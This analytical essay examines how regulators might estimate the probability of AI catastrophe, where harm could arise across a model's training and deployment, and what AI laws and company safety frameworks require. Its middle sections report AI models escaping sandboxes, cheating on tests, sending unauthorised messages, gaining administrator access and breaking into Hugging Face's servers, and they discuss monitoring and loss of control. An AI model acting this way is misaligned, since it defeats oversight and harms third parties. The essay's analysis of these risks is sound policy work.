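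Estimating the three parts separately is better than guessing the total, because critics can see which part they disagree with. But multiplying uncertain figures compounds the uncertainty. If the probability of each part could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the total could range from 0.1% to 73%. Even if everyone became certain that people would build extremely capable AI, the range would still be 1% to 81%. Each probability also has to assume that the earlier parts have happened. The precedents are weakest for the last part, because an invasive species is only loosely comparable to an AI system that people designed and can study.

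Tokson also argues that regulators don't need a precise figure. They have acted on pandemics and climate change without one, and he thinks maximin justifies precautions against AI. That is right, but it doesn't show that the available figures are reliable. He also cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. That can't be true of the 2023 question above, since half of the researchers answered 5% or less, though researchers also answered differently worded versions. If 10% were a sound estimate, regulators could use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and wouldn't need maximin. Tokson's argument is stronger if he uses the experts' answers only as evidence that the threat is credible.

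### When more data does not help

A 2026 forum post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, explains why waiting for more data may not settle the question. In the post, a probability is canonical if reasonable scientific approaches give about the same figure from the same evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because new observations of orbits move everyone's estimates towards the same figure.

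Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous, and another thinks the chance is 1%. Both agree that a dangerous technology would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. After a year without one, Bayes' rule lowers the first person's estimate to 49.7% and the second's to 0.99%. The estimates barely change because a year without a catastrophe is almost as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not.

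The same event can even make people disagree more. Suppose a new model finds many unknown security flaws. Someone who expects AI to escape human control will see this as a sign that its abilities are growing faster than people can manage, while someone else may see a useful warning that will lead governments to act in time.

The post goes too far in claiming that even a thousand safe years would not settle the dispute. If the danger were a constant 1% each year, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000, so such a record would be strong evidence of safety. The argument is much stronger if the danger appears only once AI passes some level of ability, because safe years before that point provide little evidence about what comes after.

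The author proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an observable warning sign and what it would mean, though reaching that agreement is probably the hard part. Suppose both accept that a certain test result has a 90% chance of occurring if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. Three independent results like this would raise the first person's estimate from 50% to 99.9% and the second's from 1% to 88%.

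The definition of the catastrophe also makes it hard to assign a probability. Some people define it as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no one can confirm that a loss is permanent within a limited time, because humanity might recover later. Two forecasters who choose different cut-offs for how long the loss must last are estimating different events. This affects the "disempowerment" part of the 2023 question much more than a forecast about the deaths of 10% of humanity, because deaths can be counted.

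### Uncertainty or just a wide range?

Experts may disagree about a probability because some of them have information that the others lack, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that the probability is unknown. In that case, sharing the information should bring their estimates closer together. But few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, although they had months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, according to the organisers' report, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor say the follow-up work traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

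Experts are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's uncertainty. The forecasts covered many subjects besides catastrophe, but the result suggests that a regulator who knew which expert to trust would still be quite uncertain.

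The range of survey answers does not amount to bounded uncertainty. If ten doctors who have never examined a patient guess that the chance of cancer is between 5% and 40%, their guesses don't show that the true chance lies in that range. Defending a range requires a reason for ruling out the values outside it. For human extinction from AI, it seems possible to rule out 0% and 99.99%, because either would require knowledge that nobody has, but it is much harder to rule out 0.01% or 30%. The uncertainty is therefore closer to Knightian uncertainty than to a range a regulator could use.

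### Cyberattacks and loss of control

The answer is different for more familiar dangers, such as cybercrime, where victims already report their losses. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. Its median expert forecast for 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress in AI and $70 billion with rapid progress. These forecasts may be wrong, but people will be able to check them in a few years.

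*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success causes $5 million in damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to 20 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage would rise to $450 million a year.

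The inputs vary in quality. For attacks without AI, Murray and colleagues used intelligence about threats, past cases and expert review. To estimate what AI adds, they took AI scores on two standard tests of hacking skill and asked how AI with those scores would change each part of the risk model. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain than the human experts' estimates.

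In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. Their models also estimate ordinary yearly damage better than they could a catastrophe, because there are many records of stolen money and none of an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using expert judgement and Monte Carlo simulation to cope with missing data. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity from the range that experts consider likely, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. This shows how the uncertainties combine, but it can't correct ranges that the experts got wrong.

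Biological attacks are an intermediate case. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the absence of recent attacks with biological weapons sets an upper limit on how likely they have been. For example, an event with a constant 6% chance of happening each year would have less than a 5% chance of not happening for 50 years. But such a limit holds only while conditions stay the same, and new AI abilities could change them. In a memo on biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities.

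Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it, has no such record. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes an international report that found experts divided on how likely it is in the next several years, with some calling it implausible and others likely. Murray and Barrett's method is meant to cover this threat too, but they tested it mostly on cyberattacks.

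*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods from other industries don't transfer easily to AI. In the 1970s, engineers estimated the chance of a severe nuclear accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and giving each a probability, which was possible because they broadly knew how a reactor could fail. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, and nobody can list its possible failures in the same way. Research on catastrophic AI risk is still mostly qualitative, and there are few ways to assign a probability to a scenario. Under European guidance, developers of the most advanced models should use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is.

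### Credible without a probability

A threat can be credible even if nobody can say how likely it is. Suppose chemists discover that a new compound blocks the same enzyme as a known nerve poison. They have good reason to take the danger seriously, because they know how the compound could kill. But they don't yet know what dose would be harmful or how many people would be exposed, so they can't say how many would die.

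The evidence about loss of control is similar. Tokson's examples show AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend and hiding their behaviour from the people checking it. Both behaviours are parts of a mechanism for catastrophe, so the threat is more than the bare possibility that Manson warned about. But the examples don't show how often a much more capable system would behave this way, or whether people could stop it.

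Whether the threat is credible also depends on which systems are being considered. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found the systems of the time incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have needed to be much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. A regulator can accept this finding and still consider the threat credible for later models.

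A precautionary principle that treats a threat as credible only if it has a probability can exclude the threats it should cover. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Officials can't apply the likelihood test to a threat whose likelihood they can't estimate.

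Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments plan for a wide variety of scenarios without ranking them by likelihood. For example, officials can work out who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, and who would have the legal power to shut it down, without knowing how likely the event is. Choosing the scenarios still takes judgement. The pilot study's priorities are also tentative, because it rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities.

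### What a defended range would change

If regulators can defend a range of probabilities, they can use break-even analysis instead of maximin. For example, if a safeguard against cyberattacks breaks even at a 2% chance of an attack, a defended range of 3% to 8% would justify the safeguard without a precise figure.

For extinction, even a very wide range of probability estimates may be enough to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. At $6 million per life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $48,000 trillion. A precaution that cost $1 trillion and eliminated the danger would break even at a probability of 1 in 48,000. The AI experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both far above that, so a regulator who trusted either group would reach the same decision.

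This break-even analysis has two problems. First, a precaution is unlikely to remove the whole danger. If it removed only a hundredth of it, the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 48,000 to about 0.2%, which is within the range of the superforecasters' answers. Second, Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records still applies. If one forecaster put the probability at 1%, far above 1 in 48,000, and another put it at one in a million, far below, no realistic track record could show which of them to believe. Break-even analysis makes the question much easier, but for loss of control the evidence may still not be enough to answer it.

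### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can list all the catastrophes AI might cause. This may be a worse problem than missing probabilities. Regulators assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is. With frontier AI, they may face kinds of harm that nobody has imagined.

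Carpenter and colleagues propose that some teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance specialists separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. Repeating the process would add scenarios to the list, but the probabilities would still rest on judgement, and nobody could tell how much the list still left out.

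An incomplete list of routes to catastrophe can give a lower limit on the total probability, but not an upper limit. Suppose the known routes have a combined chance of 1%. Unknown routes can only add to this, so the total is at least 1%, provided the estimate for the known routes is sound. That would be enough to justify a precaution that breaks even at 0.5%, but not to reject one that breaks even at 5%, because the unknown routes could bring the total above 5%.

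People can also identify an outcome, such as human extinction, without knowing every route to it. Maximin compares outcomes regardless of how they come about, so Sunstein's and Gardiner's principles can still apply to extinction if some known route makes it credible. Steel's preferred version is harder to apply because it requires a plausible mechanism, and nobody can describe the mechanism of a route they haven't imagined.

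If some possible outcomes are missing from the list, decision-makers are in a state of ignorance, which most narrowed principles were not written for. Maximin can't rank an outcome that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest adding one catch-all possibility for everything not on the list. People give it a weight between 0 and 1 according to how seriously they take it. The weight isn't a probability, and the weights across all possibilities don't have to add up to 1. People also set limits on how much better or worse one option could turn out than another if the unlisted possibility came true.

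Suppose building a new technology is better than holding back by a weighted total of 20 points across the listed possibilities, and the unlisted possibility has a weight of 0.5. If holding back is better by 10 to 100 points in the unlisted case, its weighted advantage there is 5 to 50 points. That range includes 20, so the weighted totals don't settle which option is better. If holding back is better by at least 60 points in that case, its weighted advantage is at least 30, so people should hold back.

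This gives precaution a role under ignorance, but only if people can defend the limits they set. Dominitz and Manski's example assumes that one option is safe and the other is open to unpleasant surprises. Holding back on AI could also bring unpleasant surprises, such as a disaster that more advanced AI would have prevented. A regulator who used this method to stop a training run would have to argue that the surprises from going ahead were likely to be worse.

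## At which stage of an AI model's life can catastrophic or irreversible harm arise?

An argument for stopping a training run has to identify the harm that continuing it could cause. Some of that harm could happen during training, but much of it could happen only once people use the model or obtain copies of it. Developers now sometimes add a restricted-access stage between internal use and public hosted deployment, in which they host the model for a few selected organisations.

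Undoing a step also does not necessarily undo the harm it has caused. A developer can switch off a hosted model within minutes, but if someone has already used it to shut down a hospital's computers, doing so can only prevent further attacks that use the model.

### During the training run

The first phase of training gives a model little chance to affect the outside world. The developer adjusts the model's parameters until it is good at predicting text, and uses the predictions only to make further adjustments. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Many of these tasks involve running programs, so developers put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to stop its actions from affecting anything else.

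This isolation can fail, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't intend to release. Many of the sandboxes were meant to keep copies of the models off the internet and out of contact with each other, but some copies got around both restrictions. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during one training run. The training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar tactics later.

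This is direct evidence that a model can escape its sandbox before its training ends, but much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is possible. An escape would be catastrophic only if the model could also do enormous damage outside and people failed to stop it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had found that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, but in August OpenAI wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability that could allow one.

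A developer can stop a training run at any time, but someone has to notice the problem and take it seriously. One team at OpenAI saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant it was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation under way.

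OpenAI eventually paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. So a developer can halt expensive work already under way, whereas Breyer thought officials were unlikely to halt a nearly finished project. But OpenAI paused the training only after its models had broken into another company's systems.

### What deleting the weights would prevent

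A training run also makes later harm possible, because it produces the model's parameters, or weights, and the developer learns from it how to train similar models.

Someone could steal the weights and run the model without the developer's safeguards. This would be much like an open-weight release, except that fewer people would have the weights. The evidence that this could happen is indirect. OpenAI's models gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, which suggests that a skilled attacker could get deep into a developer's network, but not that the attacker could find the weights and copy them out.

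The developer could also use the model to build a stronger one by having it write code, run experiments or produce training data. Any catastrophe would then come from the successor, even if the original model never left the company.

A successful run might also lead competitors to follow, because it shows that an ability is achievable and gives them a reason to pursue it. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. That is good evidence that competitors catch up, but it doesn't show how much any single run speeds them up, since they may have been working towards the same abilities anyway.

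Deleting the weights would deal with only some of these dangers.

| Route to harm | Would deleting the weights prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The model escapes its sandbox during the run | Only further harm, and only if no copy exists elsewhere |
| Someone steals the weights | Yes, if the developer deletes every copy before the theft |
| The developer uses the model to build a stronger one | Only further use; the code, data and successor models remain |
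| Competitors follow | No, because they already know what is achievable |

Training is therefore partly reversible. The developer can delete the model, but people will still have what they learned from it, and the developer could train a similar one by paying for another run. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Keeping the weights instead of deleting them lets researchers study what went wrong, but leaves a risk that they will be stolen.

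### Internal use

A model can cause harm during internal use, even though far fewer people have access to it than after a public launch. In the July incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when copies of one unreleased research model got online and looked for answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to do this, and it didn't improve their scores.

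Impossible tasks seem to have been part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the copies discussed with each other during the incident. Some copies refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But others carried on, so good behaviour by most copies of a model may not be enough when a developer runs many at once.

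OpenAI had also given the models weaker safeguards than its public products have, partly to measure what they could do. In later tests, ChatGPT's instructions and software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, so the same model can be more dangerous inside a laboratory than in a public product. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

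The copies first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, but OpenAI didn't connect its models to the break-in until July 20. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing may limit the damage from another incident, but it can't recover data that a model has already taken.

Fortune (2026) reports that the same OpenAI model also escaped its sandboxes in other tests, without entering another company's systems, and that Anthropic's Mythos model gained unauthorised internet access during safety testing. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe.

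Catastrophe could also arise more slowly if AI speeds up AI research, so that developers reach dangerous abilities before anyone has adequate safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying this acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR's researchers examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

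The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

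In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also tests public models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly in these models and becoming harder to measure. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. This means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They published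 the forecast quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

Faster research isn't harmful in itself and could help people develop safeguards sooner, but it becomes dangerous if AI abilities improve faster than safeguards do. If a safeguard takes a year to develop however fast other research goes, a company that has doubled its pace will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in two years. Ending a model's use in research wouldn't undo the discoveries it had already helped the company make.

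### Restricted access and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. The company said the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread to careless or malicious users.

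Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to release this model generally, but hoped to release other models of its class once it had better safeguards.

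Some people thought the danger was exaggerated. By May, cybersecurity specialists were reacting more calmly than governments, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI then reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it, both of which an attacker must be able to do.

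Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms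 and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

The model's abilities were real, but nobody knows how much damage a public launch would have done. The restriction makes this hard to find out, since a lack of attacks with Mythos Preview could mean either that the danger was small or that the precaution worked. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities had been widely available, people would have had to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

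By restricting access, Anthropic kept its options open while others used the time to fix flaws. If the model was seven months ahead in April, a model exactly on the trend would match it in about November, or between July 2026 and May 2027 across Epoch AI's interval. The restriction therefore gave defenders months rather than years. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that progress in open models was already undermining the restriction. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

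Even when access to a model is restricted, an approved user could misuse it, or someone could steal that user's login. Anthropic can withdraw access in either case, but an attacker who has already used the model to find a flaw can exploit that flaw until somebody fixes it.

### Public hosted deployment

The developer of a public hosted model still controls the weights but can't vet every user, so safeguards have to work against many more attempts at misuse. If 10,000 people try to use the model for a serious attack and the safeguards stop 99.9% of them, ten still get help.

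According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025, but its 2026 edition described actual incidents, such as state-level actors using AI for partly autonomous attacks. TechInformed reports that when British and American government evaluators had models attack a simulated company network, four public models with closed weights completed the whole attack at least once. The highest success rates were six and seven out of ten attempts.

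A model that succeeds against a simulated network may fail against a well-defended real one. Sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a disaster. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that other tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

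Whether such attacks could be catastrophic depends on the harm threshold. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime may already cost around $500 billion a year. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, the financial loss that counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Mass deaths would require something much worse, such as a long failure of power or water supplies, and neither the real attacks nor the simulations show that public models can cause that.

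A developer that hosts its model can block a user, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. This is the main advantage of hosting, but it works only if the developer notices the misuse in time. Withdrawing a model that many businesses rely on would also be expensive, so a developer might hesitate if the evidence of danger were unclear.

### Open-weight release

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because each copy works without the developer's servers. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but people who have saved the files can keep using, modifying and sharing the model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that once the files are widely distributed, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards.

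Open-weight release therefore makes any mistake about a model's abilities much more serious, because no developer can quarantine every copy of a published model. OpenAI could quarantine the model behind the July incident. In August, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also drew attention for escaping a test sandbox to look up answers online. Moonshot had planned to publish the model's weights by July 27, before the escape drew attention.

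UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly evaluated K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the best earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. According to TechInformed, the evaluators concluded that K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial network access. Such attacks would be serious, but far short of a global catastrophe.

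Moonshot launched K3 on its own servers on July 16, 11 days before the deadline for publishing the weights. Such a gap lets a developer learn about a model while it can still withhold the weights, though 11 days is a short time to discover an unfamiliar danger.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Moonshot says open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But a developer that waits can still provide this benefit later.

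### A precaution taken during training

If a developer can't correct an open-weight model after release, its best chance to remove a dangerous ability is before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 that it launched in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. It said it did not want to publish weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability.

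*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and Moonshot wanted to keep that kind of strength.

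The removal made a difference by Moonshot's own standard, because K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's open model but would have scored higher without it. However, this standard compares a model with what is already available, so it doesn't show that either model is safe to publish. People who download K3.1 Pro might also be able to restore some of the missing skill by training it further.

Precautions during training can stop short of a ban. A developer can go ahead with a run but leave out data that would make the model more dangerous. This works best for abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and less well for those that come with general intelligence.

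### The stages compared

The table covers the main routes to severe harm. The evidence column shows how well established each route is, not how likely a catastrophe is.

| Stage | Route to severe harm | Strength of evidence | What people can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The model escapes its sandbox | Direct evidence of escapes, but none of catastrophe | Stop the run and delete the weights, but not reverse harm outside |
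| After training | Theft, stronger successors or competitors following | Indirect for theft; stronger for successors and competitors | Delete the weights, but not the knowledge gained |
| Internal use | Loss of control, or research that outpaces safeguards | Direct for a break-in at another company; tentative for faster research | Stop using the model, but not recover private data or reverse discoveries |
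| Restricted access | Misuse by an approved user or through a stolen login | Strong for hacking ability; weak for actual harm | Withdraw access and fix known flaws |
| Public hosted deployment | Misuse by some of a very large number of users | Real attacks and successful simulations, but no evidence of mass deaths | Block users or withdraw the model, but not reverse completed attacks |
| Open-weight release | Misuse or loss of control without the developer's safeguards | Good for attacks on weak systems; weak for catastrophe | Improve defences, but not recall the model |

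## What do AI laws and company safety frameworks require at each stage?

Existing AI rules resemble narrowed precautionary principles because each specifies a severe harm, what developers must know before they are required to act, and what they must then do. Most have two triggers. Developers who train a model with enough computation must assess it and publish the results, even if no one has seen signs of danger. Restrictions on releasing the model or developing it further usually apply only if there is evidence that it has a dangerous capability.

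### How bad is a catastrophe?

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has the most exact definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following, as listed in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

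The definition covers developing, storing, using and deploying a model, so it includes a finished model stored on a server where someone could steal it.

Fifty casualties is a very low threshold compared with the 10 million deaths in the earlier test of a training ban. It is also low compared with the law's own financial threshold, since 50 deaths valued at $6 million each come to $300 million. But Stefánsson's objection to sharp harm thresholds has little force here because SB 53 mostly requires planning and reporting.

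The companies' frameworks address much worse events. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives no general figure and refers to existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it refers to consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

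The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act does not set a minimum number of deaths for harm to count as large-scale.

### The European test for going ahead

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reports that the rules cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which included all the frontier models of the time. Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may also do so in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, were due to start on August 2, 2026.

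The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) comes closest of these texts to a precautionary principle that covers training. A company that signs it divides each systemic risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and decides in advance which tiers are acceptable. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, the company must first make them acceptable, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market.

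The judgement has to include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests underestimated it, or the safeguards fail. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of virology tasks, and a new model completes 40%. If better prompting could add 8 points and later improvements another 5, the model might reach 53%. The company should then treat the model as if it had already reached 50%.

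The chapter doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and nobody knows what score on a virology test corresponds to the start of a catastrophe. The 50% threshold is a guess, and a margin below it only corrects for errors in measuring the model.

The chapter also endorses the precautionary principle by name for systemic risks that can't be completely assessed with the available data. In practice, when companies identify risks, they should consider where AI research is heading, not only what current models can do. They should also use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for more careful assessment, but it doesn't automatically stop a training run.

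The test has two limits. First, companies write their own acceptance criteria, so a company willing to take larger risks can pass more easily. Second, the AI Act generally exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The Code can apply while a company trains a model it plans to sell in Europe, but it may not cover a model that is never released. OpenAI did not intend to release the research models that caused trouble in the summer of 2026.

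### Plans and reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They choose what the framework contains, as long as it addresses the topics the law lists. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million.

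That list includes internal use, so a large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively inside the company. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. This gives officials some warning about models the public has never seen. But the law has no acceptance test like the European one, so a developer that reports a serious risk and follows its own framework can keep using the model.

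The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the bill in December after negotiating changes. An amendment in March 2026 replaced much of the text, and the law no longer contains the prohibition. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California now share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical safety frameworks, although New York is also creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

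The lost prohibition covered only deployment, so even the original bill would not have stopped a training run.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's framework sets one capability level that restricts deployment and a higher one that also restricts development. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

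In August 2026, preliminary tests suggested that a model called Astra might reach the higher level, Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security for the company's research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the company prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. A Critical rating therefore imposes conditions on development and release but doesn't permanently forbid either.

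*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20% and that OpenAI was revising the framework itself. An April 2025 revision had already allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

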